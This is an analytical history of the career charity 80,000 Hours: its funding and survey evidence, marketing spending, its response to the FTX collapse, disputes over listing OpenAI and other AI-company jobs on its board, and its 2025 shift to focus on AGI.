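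Respondents first listed anything in their lives that had increased their expected positive impact, such as a friend's remark or a supportive family, and picked the four most important. They then rated how much each of 34 organisations, writings and groups had helped or hindered them, and named the three that had helped most. Open Philanthropy turned the ratings into points, subtracting points for harm, and also calculated versions that gave some respondents more weight.

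80,000 Hours was among the most helpful influences on several of these measures, along with the Centre for Effective Altruism, local and university groups, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and the writings of Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Peter Singer. But no influence received more than 10% of the points. Only about 38% of the 867 factors respondents chose as most important were named people or items of the kind on the list of 34, and many of the others were things like an altruistic temperament.

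The results support the view that 80,000 Hours helped a good number of people whom Open Philanthropy valued. But like the EA Survey, this survey mostly missed people who had lost interest. Most of the effects probably dated from 2015 to 2018, before the large grants. Leaders of some of the organisations on the list, including 80,000 Hours, had advised Open Philanthropy on the survey's design. Open Philanthropy treated the findings as one input among many. The February 2020 grant came before the survey, but the findings were available for the grants of 2022 and later.

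The *EA Survey 2020*, a larger and more open survey run the same year by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, also recorded negative effects. 37.1% of respondents named the 80,000 Hours website among the largest influences on their ability to do good, and 9.6% said 80,000 Hours had negatively affected their involvement in the movement. Only personal contacts were named more often as a negative influence, at 13.2%. Rethink Priorities thought these two ranked highest probably because so many people had come across them.

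### What the money bought

80,000 Hours' costs more than tripled between 2020 and 2024. The figures below come from the review that 80,000 Hours published in 2025.

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costs | $3.15m | $3.41m | $6.66m | $9.09m | $10.38m |
| Full-time equivalent staff and contractors | 14.7 | 16.1 | 24.1 | 34.0 | 36.8 |
| Website visits | 3.5m | 2.8m | 4.6m | 6.0m | 6.6m |
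| Hours of podcast listening | 129,000 | 196,000 | 275,000 | 306,000 | 375,000 |
| Advice calls | 284 | 831 | 1,423 | 1,507 | 1,317 |
| Newsletter subscribers at year end | 179,000 | 171,000 | 279,000 | 429,000 | 563,000 |

Most of the increase went on staff and marketing. Marketing spending rose from about $120,000 in 2021 to about $3 million in 2024. All other spending stayed at roughly the same level per full-time worker, about $204,000 in 2021 and $200,000 in 2024, so its total grew because the organisation employed more people.

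The number of advice calls grew most before 2022, when costs were still low. From 2022 to 2024, costs rose by 56%, while the time people spent with 80,000 Hours' content, excluding most of the time that came from paid marketing, rose by 30%. The later money was not necessarily less useful, because new staff need time to become productive and an hour on the website may matter far more to one reader than to another.

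The grants awarded from 2022 to 2024 total $26.8 million, slightly more than the $26.1 million that 80,000 Hours spent in those years. They may not have covered all its costs, because some of the money, especially from the October 2024 grant, was probably for later years.

### Paid marketing

80,000 Hours hired a full-time marketer in January 2022. By May its newsletter was on course to grow four times as fast as before, so 80,000 Hours hired two more people and raised money for marketing separately from the rest of its budget. Open Philanthropy gave it $3 million for marketing in June, according to the grant page *80,000 Hours — Marketing (2022)*.

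According to a post by its head of marketing, 80,000 Hours spent $2.65 million on its marketing programme in 2022, about 40% of its total costs. This included $1.04 million for free books for people who joined the newsletter, $910,000 for sponsoring selected content creators and $338,000 for digital advertisements. Most of the advertisements targeted students and graduates of leading English-speaking universities.

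About 167,000 people joined the newsletter in 2022, compared with 30,000 in 2021. If marketing brought in all of them, it cost $16 per new subscriber. But the total number of subscribers rose by only about 108,000, so tens of thousands must have left the list during the year. The value of those who stayed is harder to measure. If one new subscriber in 1,000 moved to a much better career, each move would have cost about $16,000, or $160,000 if only one in 10,000 did.

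People took about two years on average to change careers after first hearing of 80,000 Hours, so in early 2023 the staff couldn't know which figure was closer. They did have results from a small experiment with social media advertisements in 2017, but these depended heavily on what counted as a success. Eighteen months after the advertisements, 70 people who had discovered 80,000 Hours through them said that their career plans had changed, and at least one had switched to a career that the staff were especially excited about.

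The head of marketing expected people who came through advertisements to be less interested in the advice than other readers, and almost every measure suggested that they were. She thought the work could still be worthwhile if enough of them were strongly interested. She also wrote that advertising could make the movement grow too fast, that repeated advertisements could annoy people, and that a clumsy first encounter could put someone off ideas they would otherwise have accepted later. Many of the most successful promotions reached heavily male audiences, such as viewers of science and engineering channels on YouTube.

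From 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours spent $4.8 million on social media advertisements and YouTube sponsorships, not counting its book giveaway. Results generally met or exceeded expectations until the second quarter of 2025, when an internal analysis suggested that the advertisements were not attracting "particularly promising users" as cheaply as the staff wanted. 80,000 Hours kept the giveaway but decided to reduce marketing spending from about $3 million a year to about $1 million and to put more effort into its own videos and other content.

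The published account does not give a cost per promising user, so outsiders cannot tell whether the advertising narrowly missed its target or failed badly. Early measures such as subscriptions seem to have been a poor guide to the outcome that mattered. In 2017, Open Philanthropy had asked for evidence that marketing increased such measures or, ideally, changed people's plans, and had made part of the money conditional on results. Its short public descriptions of the later marketing grants do not mention such a condition.

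80,000 Hours deserves some credit for publishing a disappointing result about a programme on which it had spent millions. The retreat may have been brief, though. In its job advertisement *Open position* (May 2026), 80,000 Hours put its marketing spending since 2022 at around $2 million a year and said it aimed to "scale quickly" over the next few years.

### Sam Bankman-Fried and the collapse of FTX

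Sam Bankman-Fried founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which went bankrupt in November 2022 and left its customers unable to withdraw their money. Prosecutors charged him the following month, and a jury in New York convicted him of fraud in November 2023. He had often told journalists that he went into finance only because of earning to give, as Fortune (2022) reported, and that he began trading cryptocurrency for the same reason.

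80,000 Hours had encouraged Sam Bankman-Fried to earn to give and had presented him to readers as a success. Its statement *Regarding the collapse of FTX* (2022) acknowledged both, and staff began to remove passages that held him up as a good example. They left some other mentions for transparency, including one in a post on the growth of effective altruism in 2021. At the end of November they also removed links to his foundation, the FTX Future Fund, which they had recommended as a place to work or apply for money.

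80,000 Hours' *Our donors* lists Sam Bankman-Fried as giving between £100,000 and £400,000 before 2017, and his trading firm, Alameda Research, as giving between £50,000 and £100,000 in 2018 and 2019. Together they gave at most £500,000, while Open Philanthropy has given more than £20 million. 80,000 Hours had much more to lose from the damage to its reputation than from losing him as a donor.

The wider movement lost a major source of money when FTX collapsed. Open Philanthropy had no funds in FTX, but it noted how quickly the FTX Foundation had become a large funder of longtermist and effective altruist organisations. It said it would raise its standard for grants but still expected to spend billions of dollars on longtermist work. 80,000 Hours evidently met the higher standard, since it received its largest grants up to that point over the next two years.

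Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, wrote that effective altruism had either encouraged Bankman-Fried's unethical behaviour or given him a convenient excuse for it, and that "either is bad". He did not mention the possibility, which nobody can rule out, that Bankman-Fried would have done the same without the movement's ideas. The staff at 80,000 Hours did not use that possibility as a defence. They thought it plausible that his willingness to maximise with little regard for other considerations had contributed to the collapse.

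Suppose a donor can stake everything on a bet with a 51% chance of doubling the money and a 49% chance of losing it all. The average result is a gain of 2%, so a donor who looks only at the average should accept the bet every time it is offered. After ten such bets, the chance of having lost everything is 99.9%. If some of the money belongs to other people, they lose it too, without having agreed to the bet.

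In May 2023, 80,000 Hours (2023) listed the changes it had made to its advice. It now advised readers to generally limit the possible damage before pursuing a large gain, both for themselves and for the world. In its article on earning to give, it used Bankman-Fried as a negative example and was more sceptical of trying to become extremely rich in order to give to charity, though it did not reject the idea. The staff wrote more about character, accidental harm and the accountability of powerful people. They also warned more strongly against doing things that seem very wrong by ordinary standards in the name of a greater good, and changed some references to doing "the most good" to "more good".

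The staff also began to check the people in their case studies more carefully and put slightly less emphasis on getting involved in the effective altruism community. They took founding new projects off the list of priority paths, partly because less money was available for them after FTX collapsed and partly because so many people had already started one.

80,000 Hours still stood by the vast majority of its advice, and the changes did not affect its ranking of global problems. The changes addressed the criticism that it had praised ambition without enough warning. Its trust in Bankman-Fried was a harder problem to address. More careful checks on case studies might catch a false claim about someone's career, but would have had little chance of uncovering a fraud at a private company that had also deceived its investors.

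80,000 Hours also lost its chief executive because of the collapse, when Howie Lempel left to run its parent charity, Effective Ventures Foundation UK, on an interim basis. Brenton Mayer stood in for him. After Lempel decided in October 2023 not to return, 80,000 Hours began a formal search for a successor, and it appointed Niel Bowerman in January 2024. The staff said the long uncertainty had made it harder to plan ambitiously, although the organisation continued to grow throughout 2023, when its costs rose by 36%.

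## The job board and the dispute over jobs at AI companies, 2018 to 2024

80,000 Hours runs a job board to help readers who accept its ranking of problems find an employer. Running the board has also forced the staff to decide which jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind they should recommend to strangers, a question their articles could leave open.

80,000 Hours redesigned the board in 2018 and increased the number of vacancies on it from about 20 to over 100. Traffic doubled compared with the first half of the year, and the board became one of the five most popular pages on the site. 80,000 Hours published about 1,000 vacancies in 2019 and, by its own later count, 1,820 in 2020, 3,212 in 2021, 4,317 in 2022, 5,210 in 2023 and 5,498 in 2024. The 2018 figures are for vacancies on the board at one time and the later ones are annual totals, so growth since the redesign was less steep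 than it looks.

In an advertisement for someone to run the job board, 80,000 Hours described it as the second most common entry point to the site, after the homepage. Many people therefore saw vacancies before any article about how to judge them. Users spent about 670 hours a month on the board, more than on any other single page.

### How the staff choose vacancies

The staff regularly check the vacancy pages of a list of organisations and take suggestions from experts, colleagues and the public. According to 80,000 Hours' FAQ about the board, they normally spend less than a minute on a vacancy if they know the organisation and the type of role. They take longer over unfamiliar ones and sometimes consult an outside expert.

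The staff assess vacancies quickly because there are so many. In 2019, when one person worked mainly on the board, the staff looked at about 20,000 vacancies and published one in 20. At that rate, they would have looked at about 110,000 to find the 5,498 they published in 2024. Spending a minute on each would take about 1,800 hours, most of a working year for one person. The selection rate may well have changed since 2019, but nobody can investigate the internal politics of each employer at anything like this volume.

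A job can qualify for the board by helping someone contribute to solving one of 80,000 Hours' top problems or by building career capital for doing so later. Many jobs do both. Conor Barnes, who runs the board, gives two examples of jobs that build career capital: one at a think tank, where someone can learn about policy, and one at a cybersecurity organisation, where they can gain experience in AI security. He thinks the board's users should see jobs that prepare them for the most impactful roles as well as the roles themselves.

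Each vacancy appears as a card with the employer's name, a short description of the employer, and tags for details such as the problem area and the years of experience the employer wants. Jobs in the career-capital category are tagged "Career development". A button links to the employer's own advertisement.

80,000 Hours tells users to treat a listing as a positive signal and the absence of one as neutral. The staff know less about some problem areas than others, struggle to review jobs outside the United States and Britain, and can't read every advertisement from a very large employer. They also warn that the number of jobs listed in an area doesn't show how important they think it is. In early 2020 they spent about a fifth of their job board time on problems outside their top priorities, and listed a significant number of jobs in global health and in ending factory farming.

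### Impact or career capital

One early complaint was about the job board as a whole. A critic on the EA Forum had thought it was a list of high-impact jobs, and was dismayed to learn that some were there mainly for career capital. In a Twitter poll, the critic said that the board mixed the two kinds of job and that readers had no way to tell them apart, and asked whether people had known this and whether it was important.

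Of 140 votes, 55% were for "didn't know, and it's important". The other three answers got about 15% each. One of them was also for people who hadn't known, so around 70% of voters had not known.

This is weak evidence about the board's users. The voters were people who follow effective altruism on Twitter and chose to answer, some of them may never have used the board, and the wording suggested there was a problem. But some of the bias runs the other way, because these voters should know more about the board than someone who found it through a search engine, and most of them had still misunderstood it.

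The misunderstanding could do real damage. Suppose an engineer with plenty of career capital from a good technology company wants a job with more impact, and takes one at an AI company listed on the board. If the staff listed that job only for the experience it offers, she has given up a good position for career capital she already had, and may be helping a company whose work 80,000 Hours considers risky.

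Niel Bowerman, who then oversaw the board, replied that the staff could not feasibly estimate how much of each job's value lay in impact and how much in career capital. His colleague Kush Kan explained that every job offers some of each. That is true, but the proportions differ, and a reader comparing a senior post in pandemic preparedness with a junior one at a general think tank would still like to know which one the staff chose for its direct effect. The later "Career development" tag suggests that a rough separation was feasible.

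Kush Kan also said the staff planned to highlight the organisations they thought most promising in each problem area, rewrite the board's tagline and FAQ, and add a feedback form to the homepage. They would link each employer to its page on the EA Forum, where users could find criticism of it. The critic welcomed the highlighting of top organisations but doubted that people read the FAQ. The critic also thought the Forum links were inadequate because the Forum had no obvious place to argue that an employer was harmful.

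In September 2023 the critic wrote that changes to the board had mostly resolved the complaint, but in August 2026 added that the board looked misleading again. Barnes has denied that the career-capital label is hidden, noting that it appears on every card in the category and that the menu of problem areas explains it.

### Early complaints about OpenAI and Anthropic

In May 2023 another critic emailed 80,000 Hours about the OpenAI and Anthropic jobs it listed under AI safety. Some did not look like safety work. One was for an IT engineer to support OpenAI's Mac computers, local network and audiovisual equipment. Another was for a software engineer to build OpenAI's products. Anthropic wanted a product manager to prototype new uses for its models, and a "prompt engineer and librarian" to document good ways of instructing them.

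The critic thought that listing these jobs helped the companies compete. OpenAI's push to build ever larger models had led Google and others to copy it, and Anthropic seemed to be following. Sending them strong engineers would speed this up, whatever the engineers intended. The board also gave applicants no warning. Its cards described Anthropic as a safety company that built reliable systems, and at the top of the board 80,000 Hours told users that its staff had "handpicked" the jobs to help them tackle the world's most pressing problems. The critic guessed that more than half of the audience knew little about the companies' history.

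80,000 Hours removed one job, for a software engineer on OpenAI's human data team. Staff said the advertisement now looked more focused on making AI powerful than the version they first received. A careful initial review was therefore not always enough, because employers could change the text later.

The critic thought little else had changed and went public in February 2024. The staff then removed the prompt engineer job too, because they had concluded it fell below their current standard. In June 2023 they had added links from their descriptions of the leading AI companies to an article about working there. They now found that someone had accidentally deleted the links while editing the board's database a few weeks before the public complaint. The staff restored the links, but the descriptions had lacked even this indirect warning for those weeks.

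Benjamin Hilton, who wrote the 2022 AI profile, defended the wider practice by saying that working at these companies could be the best career step for some readers, "even in non-safety roles", and that this was the core reason for listing such jobs. His explanation answers the charge that staff had mistaken IT support for safety research, but not why the jobs appeared under AI safety, where readers would naturally assume that they reduced the risk.

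### The article on working at AI companies

The staff's main defence was the linked article, *Should you work at a leading AI lab?*, which 80,000 Hours published in June 2023. It covered both safety and non-safety roles, and called working at a leading lab an important option whose impact is complex to assess.

There were three main arguments for working at AI companies: many roles could reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe or lead to others that would, the companies were among the best places to build career capital specific to AI, and an employee might be able to influence a company's approach to governance, security and standards. Hilton made the career-capital argument in very general terms, saying that people learn a great deal from any high-performing team and that the top AI companies also offered a prestigious name and impressive contacts.

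The main argument against was that a new employee might help to build the dangerous systems sooner. 80,000 Hours accepted that some roles could do substantial harm and that readers should probably avoid some of them. But it gave several reasons why work on AI's capabilities might be less harmful than it sounds, or even useful:

- The line between capabilities research and safety research is blurred, and people have a poor record of predicting which research will turn out to help with safety.
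- A relatively cautious company that moves fast may discourage less cautious ones from entering the field.
- Much of the work that makes models more useful probably does not make them more dangerous.

The first reason is weaker than it seems, because if nobody can tell which capabilities research will help with safety, nobody can tell which safety research will mostly improve products. The second depends on the leading company being more cautious than its rivals, which is hard for outsiders to know and became harder to believe of OpenAI in 2024. The third is plausible for many products, but revenue from harmless products can pay for the next, more powerful model.

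80,000 Hours staff presented the question of capabilities work as unsettled. Their *Anonymous advice* put it to 11 experts, who gave conflicting answers. One thought the considerations on both sides were similar in size. Another thought nobody yet had a plan for keeping AGI from destroying the world.

80,000 Hours also wrote in the article that a suitable person would have an excellent understanding of the risks from future AI systems and, for some roles, would be comfortable making many quick and morally ambiguous decisions. Few people could tell from a job card whether they met this description.

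### Why OpenAI lost trust in 2024

In the first half of 2024 several things became public about OpenAI that made it harder to defend as a cautious company.

OpenAI had set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI far more capable than themselves, and had promised it 20% of the computing power the company had at the time. The team did not receive anything close to that, according to Raymond Arnold, a member of the AI safety community who posts as Raemon. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, left, and OpenAI disbanded the team. He and another former employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, publicly doubted that the company would handle AGI responsibly.

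It also emerged that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company or disclose that they had signed. One forum commenter described this as unlawfully threatening to destroy millions of dollars of value to keep negative information from getting out. An earlier group of safety researchers had left with little public criticism, and the agreements made it unclear whether they had few concerns or could not talk about them.

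Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, said the board learned about ChatGPT from Twitter. She said the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had not told the board that he owned the OpenAI startup fund and had repeatedly given it false information about the company's safety processes. She also said that he lied to other board members to try to remove her after she published a research paper. Toner was on one side of a bitter dispute, but the evidence for the exit agreements did not depend on her account.

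### Arnold's case and Barnes's reply

In July 2024 Arnold called on 80,000 Hours to remove every OpenAI job from its board, and on other effective altruist organisations to do the same. He did not raise it privately first because he had found private discussion of such things "more paralyzing than helpful". He singled out 80,000 Hours because he thought its board was the largest source of recruits from the movement. He would have preferred it to remove Anthropic's jobs too, though he considered that case less clear.

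Arnold could imagine good reasons for someone to work at OpenAI if they had a definite plan for staying focused on safety, getting on with the leadership and choosing research that reduced the risk instead of improving the next product. But he thought this took unusual skill and knowledge of the company, and that a public list of vacancies was a poor way to find such people. He did not object in principle to articles that helped readers think the decision through, but he disagreed with the existing one and thought it needed revising.

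He said he would reconsider his view if Altman left, but that an apology from Altman would count for little. It would also sway him, though less, if senior leaders admitted how the company had broken its commitments, held people accountable and explained what evidence would make them stop building larger models. He thought a new safety team or a promise to support regulation would be too easy to fake.

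Barnes agreed with much of this. He wrote that OpenAI had been significantly manipulative and that he no longer trusted it to prioritise existential safety. But he thought the board existed to show people particular jobs, not to endorse the organisations offering them, and that a company could offer a good job even if he disagreed with its mission.

He also revealed that the policy had already changed. Since the news a month earlier, the board had listed only information security and direct safety roles at OpenAI, a small percentage of the jobs the company advertised. Before that, Barnes said, it had also listed some with a looser connection to safety. His description understated the change, because only five months earlier Hilton had defended listing non-safety roles for career capital. For OpenAI, 80,000 Hours had now dropped that reason, one of its two for listing jobs.

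80,000 Hours now gives a longer version of Barnes's defence in its answers about the board. It argues that different people at a large organisation do very different things, and that governments and technology companies are too important to several of its top problems for socially minded people to avoid them altogether. It still says that taking a job that directly causes a lot of harm "for the greater good" almost never makes sense, but that other jobs at a harmful organisation may be worth taking if they are significantly better than the alternatives. They need to be significantly better because the organisation may change an employee's values and working there may signal support for what it does.

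### Help with recruitment

Arnold thought effective altruists should stop giving OpenAI free advertising. This is easier to accept for jobs in sales or product development, which the board no longer listed, than for jobs in information security. Barnes argued that even if OpenAI were reckless, the world would be safer if competitors could not get its models, so someone who protected those models would still be doing good work.

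Arnold found this reasonable and chose not to press the point, but he still favoured removing OpenAI's jobs completely. He thought OpenAI had exploited the movement and that the right response was pressure, which meant letting the company find its own security staff. He admitted he had no decisive argument for this. One job board can't put much pressure on a company as famous as OpenAI, though it might have had more effect if other organisations had followed, as he hoped.

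Another commenter asked whether the board should advertise a job as an environmental manager at British Petroleum. Cleaning up spills is good work, but it also improves the company's reputation, which helps it sell oil. The same could be true of a safety researcher whose work makes a model more acceptable to customers and regulators. This is a real drawback, but whether it outweighs the benefit depends in both cases on how much harm the employee prevents and how much extra business the company wins as a result.

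### What a safety title is worth

The argument about reputation is stronger when a company describes ordinary product work as safety research. Arnold worried about this practice, known as "safetywashing". It could mislead the public and give employees a distorted idea of what safety research is, which might make them worse at it later.

His example was a job on OpenAI's alignment science team. The duties included running machine learning experiments, writing clean code and finding ways to use language models in alignment research. Arnold thought there was a 60% chance that this was really a capabilities job with some talk of alignment. He asked Barnes how he would know if OpenAI attached the word "alignment" to jobs that did nothing for safety.

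Barnes replied that he already left out some OpenAI jobs with safety in the description because he lacked confidence in them. Increasingly, he judged the team and not the individual advertisement:

- The alignment science team worked on making AI follow human intentions even when people could no longer supervise it directly, and he was excited for people to join it.
- The preparedness team tracked catastrophic risks from the most capable models, and he thought that was worth doing.
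- The safety systems team did some useful work, such as looking for new kinds of failure, but its safety work might blend into product work. He thought the board might need to be more selective there.

He would reconsider a team if it published no relevant safety research within about a year, or if OpenAI gave it a goal with less emphasis on safety. He did not expect the descriptions to be "straightforward lies".

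Arnold thought this missed the more likely ways of being misled. A team might sincerely believe that studying present-day models would help with far more powerful ones, and be wrong about how much it was learning. Or a company might use "alignment" so loosely that the description was technically accurate. OpenAI's broken promise about computing power also showed that its written commitments were a poor guide to what a team could do. Another commenter had heard that OpenAI staff were under a lot of pressure to make their safety work help with products.

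Arnold has the stronger argument. A job advertisement is evidence of what a company wants applicants to believe. Barnes's publication test is sensible but takes a year, so someone who joined OpenAI on the first day would have worked there for that year before 80,000 Hours drew any conclusion.

But a 60% chance that the job is mislabelled would not by itself justify removing it. If the job is 60% likely to do harm and 40% likely to do good, it is still worth taking on average if the good would be more than 1.5 times as large as the harm. Neither of them estimated how large the good or the harm would be. Even so, a reader who knew that the staff's critics put the odds at 60% might ask the employer very different questions at an interview.

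### Who needs the board to find OpenAI

A commenter wondered who would do good work at OpenAI, the best-known AI company in the world, but needed 80,000 Hours to find out about it. Someone who discovers OpenAI only through the board probably knows too little about AI to contribute to safety. The listing may persuade someone who has heard of the company but is unsure whether to apply, though mainly because that person trusts 80,000 Hours and infers that it approves.

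This argument has a gap, because people can know about a company without knowing about its vacancies, and an experienced security engineer may never have considered that an AI company needed her skills. The board gives her new information. Bob's case is a bigger problem for Barnes's position, because it means the board influences people partly through the endorsement that Barnes said it did not give.

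Barnes would not list a job he thought did net harm, even if he hoped a user would do less harm in it than whoever else might take it, because he considered this too morally fraught to propose to a stranger. He also would not list a job that a person had to do badly to have a good effect. He might list a job in which the average recruit would make the world worse but a user of the board would make it better, though he couldn't think of an example.

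These limits fit 80,000 Hours' decision in 2015 to stop excusing harmful work on the grounds that someone else would do it. But the last limit assumes that the board's users understand AI risk better than other applicants, which must have become less true as the audience grew. 80,000 Hours' marketers expected people who came through advertisements to be less interested in its advice. Critics added that many users were young and had never had to resist pressure from an employer, such as pressure to share a safety finding with colleagues building the next model.

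### Safety staff inside the company

Supporters of working at AI companies had argued in the February 2024 discussion that safety researchers inside a company can see what it is doing, and that colleagues who build the models may take the risks more seriously if they have lunch with someone who worries about them. They also argued that an employee can report reckless behaviour or create a written record of concerns, and that people who care about safety will already be in place if the company's politics change.

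The departures from OpenAI were evidence against this, because people who had tried to improve the company from within had concluded that they could not. Arnold saw no sign that the company was set up to let others succeed. The problem could also affect people who took a job there only to build career capital. As one commenter pointed out, a researcher who doesn't get the computers she needs will learn more about office politics than about research.

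Yet Arnold's case relied heavily on former insiders, without whom outsiders would have known much less about the missing computing power or OpenAI's safety culture. This supports having safety staff inside AI companies, but only if they are free to speak when they leave, which the exit agreements were designed to prevent. The value of security work depends less on influence over leadership or freedom to speak, because an engineer who stops a theft has done something useful even if the chief executive never listens to her.

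### Warnings on the job cards

At the start of the July dispute, OpenAI's card described it as a leading AI company with teams working on alignment, policy and security. The card linked to the article and noted that OpenAI was "the subject of news stories relating to their safety work". Critics found this far too positive, since a reader could easily take it as praise. Barnes said he had written the line while events were unfolding and that failing to update it was his mistake. He soon changed the wording. Arnold thought the new version was better but still insufficient, and another commenter couldn't find it on the page.

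People proposed many alternatives. Arnold drafted a notice that recommended only specific jobs at OpenAI and asked applicants to judge for themselves whether a role would do more good than harm. One commenter wanted to compare working there to joining a large tobacco company to make its products less harmful. Someone else suggested removing OpenAI's logo and replacing its name with "Harmful frontier AI Lab", which another commenter thought too adversarial.

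More practically, one commenter suggested dividing the board in two. One part would list only organisations that 80,000 Hours was happy to endorse, and the other would list any job that might be valuable, preferably under a different brand. He thought readers would otherwise take listings as endorsements despite any disclaimer. He accepted that he might be wrong and said his view would shift if a survey showed that fewer than 10% of users saw a listing as an endorsement, but neither he nor Barnes cited such a survey.

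Another participant objected that separate sections would treat readers as unsophisticated. He wanted 80,000 Hours to list the jobs it thought best and be blunt about the employers, and he compared it to a rating agency, which fails if it can't give a bad rating. He pointed out that people had trusted what effective altruists said about Sam Bankman-Fried and had suffered for it. The comparison is a good one, because users couldn't see when Barnes rejected a doubtful OpenAI job. OpenAI could therefore gain credit from its best vacancies without losing any because of the others.

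One organiser of AI safety groups considered telling people not to trust 80,000 Hours at all until it put proper warnings on its job board. Others worried that such threats would make the staff defensive and the discussion less honest.

### What changed

The most substantial change, the restriction to security and direct safety roles, came before Arnold's post. The post led to a new description of OpenAI and a public explanation of how Barnes judged the company's teams. OpenAI stayed on the board, as did Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose cards also linked to the article.

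80,000 Hours staff were already revising that article. The changes between the May 2024 version, *Should you work at a leading AI company?*, and the later *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* are small but all in the same direction.

| | May 2024 | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Roles with high potential to reduce AI risk | "Many" | "Some" |
| Third advantage | A chance to shape the company's approach to governance, security and standards | High pay and prestige |
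| First drawback | Strong competition for jobs | Risk of contributing to AI that could cause extreme harm |

The earlier version mentioned the risk of contributing to harmful AI only after the difficulty of getting hired. In the later version, Koehler and her colleagues also argue that the vast majority of roles at frontier AI companies, including those outside research and engineering, probably speed up AI progress. The critic of the IT support job had told 80,000 Hours something similar in May 2023.

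## The 2025 decision to focus on AGI

On 20 March 2025, 80,000 Hours announced on the EA Forum that it would focus its new work on helping people work on a safe transition to a world with AGI. AI had topped its ranking of problems since 2016, but the staff had kept producing material about many other problems. They would now mostly stop adding to that material but leave it online.

### The argument and the goals for 2025

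80,000 Hours argued that frontier AI companies could plausibly develop AGI by 2030, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. It also argued that laws and norms for AGI were not yet in place, so people still had a chance to influence them, and that it could help more people do so. The staff also relied on their long-held views that the risks were large and that too few people worked on them. They concluded that most of the very best ways to do good with a career now involved AGI, though they still did not think everyone should work on it.

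Niel Bowerman, the chief executive, cut the definition of AGI from the announcement to keep the post short, and gave it in a comment instead. The staff mainly used a definition from researchers at Google DeepMind, under which AGI is an AI system that performs as well as at least half of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Bowerman thought AI might become strategically important even before reaching that level, for example by automating AI research.

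The staff set four goals for 2025:

- develop deeper views about the biggest risks from advanced AI and how to reduce them, by putting more staff time into studying them;
- explain why and how people can help, through written material, the podcast and videos;
- connect people with useful jobs, through more headhunting, direct approaches to promising candidates and more attention to the best vacancies;
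- build a faster-moving culture, with more automation and more staff, especially to produce content.

80,000 Hours presented these goals as a way to keep itself accountable, but the published versions contain no numbers. An outsider could check a year later whether it had made more videos, but not whether it had made as many as it hoped or whether its views of the risks had deepened.

### What would stay, shrink or stop

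Two weeks after the announcement, 80,000 Hours (2025) added tentative plans for each programme, written by Bowerman in reply to readers' questions.

| Programme | Before the change | Plan for the following months |
|---|---|---|
| Website | Sent new visitors to the general career guide | Keep doing so, perhaps mention AI sooner, and add a route for visitors already interested in it |
| New articles | Covered many problems | Cover only topics relevant to AGI |
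| Podcast | About 40% of main episodes over two years were about AI | About 80% |
| One-to-one advice | Already favoured people interested in the top problems, especially AI | Little change, but a higher bar for applicants not mainly interested in AI |
| Headhunting | Already focused on AI | No change |
| Video | New | Mostly topics relevant to AGI |

The job board would keep listing other kinds of vacancy, but with a higher bar for including them. 80,000 Hours would also do less to build the effective altruism movement and "little to no investigation" of careers unrelated to AI. The podcast faced one of the largest changes. One of its hosts wrote that about 12 of the 38 main episodes in 2024 had focused on AI, too few given how urgent the team thought the subject was. She was sad that there would be fewer episodes on invertebrate welfare and global health, which she had loved making.

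How much each programme changed depended partly on how much work on AI it would have to give up to cover other causes. Listing a vacancy at a malaria charity takes little time away from finding vacancies in AI safety, but an article about malaria might take weeks that the writer could have spent on an article about AI.

### The test for new work

The staff choose what to work on by how much it would help AI go better, not by how closely it relates to AI. An article on using chatbots to prepare for job interviews would fail this test because it would do almost nothing to reduce the risks, even though it would be entirely about AI. An article on defending against engineered pandemics might say little about how AI works, but it would pass if AI is making such pandemics easier to cause.

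One example 80,000 Hours gave was its career guide, which it still planned to publish as a book because the text was nearly ready, it already had a book deal, and the book could reach new readers and get them to think about the impact of their careers. Its recent work on mirror life was a harder case, and the staff described updates like this as a judgement call. Mirror life refers to hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary organisms, and it could be very dangerous if it escaped from a laboratory.

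The test leaves the staff a lot of discretion, because almost anything that brings in a large audience might indirectly help AI go better. They said they would also have to judge which podcast guests were worth inviting for that reason. As a rule of thumb, they told readers to expect no new articles on topics unrelated to AGI for the foreseeable future.

### From "by 2030" to "within the next decade"

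80,000 Hours also published the announcement on its own site, as *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*. The two texts are nearly the same, but the website version now describes AGI as plausible "within the next decade" where the Forum version has "by 2030". In a note, the staff say they used the 2030 wording through January 2026. They still consider AGI by 2030 plausible, but now think it more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before then. They give neither period a probability above 50%.

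People with very different forecasts could agree with the note. One might give AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 25% chance of arriving in the following five years, and so think it will probably not arrive by 2035. Another might put those chances at 35% and 45%, which makes an 80% chance by 2035.

The texts also address different readers. 80,000 Hours assured effective altruists on the Forum that "EA values" were still important. It wrote on its own site that its core values had not changed and that the principles of effective altruism had deeply informed them. The commitments are much the same, but readers need less familiarity with the movement to follow the website version.

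### The evidence for 2030

On the Forum, 80,000 Hours gave some evidence for the 2030 claim but did not try to defend it fully. It cited a forecast on the public forecasting site Metaculus, an analysis by the research group Epoch of what might limit the growth of AI models, the views of insiders at top AI companies, and a discussion of short timelines by another research group, Convergence Analysis. The insiders know the technology well but have commercial reasons to expect success. Zershaaneh Qureshi, who wrote the Convergence discussion, was about to join 80,000 Hours. Bowerman wrote the next day that he hadn't read a recent report of hers on short timelines, apparently the one cited.

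In *The case for and against AGI by 2030*, Todd attributed progress in AI to larger models, training that teaches models to reason, more time for them to think, and software that lets them carry out multi-step tasks. Whether AGI arrives by 2030 depends largely on how long these sources of progress last.

The Metaculus forecast drew the most specific criticism. David Mathers, a commenter, pointed out that an AI system could meet the question's criteria by passing tests of coding and general knowledge, assembling a complicated model car and imitating a person in conversation. None of these tasks takes days or weeks, and none tests whether the system can learn a new job as fast as a person. Bowerman agreed that the question was a "mediocre proxy" for AGI. He had included it mainly to show how much expectations had changed. According to his colleague Cody Fenwick, the forecast was around 2056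 to 2058 in March 2022 and had moved to 2030 by the announcement.

The forecast moved by more than 25 years in three years, and it could move back. In July 2026, Metaculus's list of AGI questions showed October 2032 as the forecast date for the first general AI system. That is later than the date in the original announcement but consistent with the revised one.

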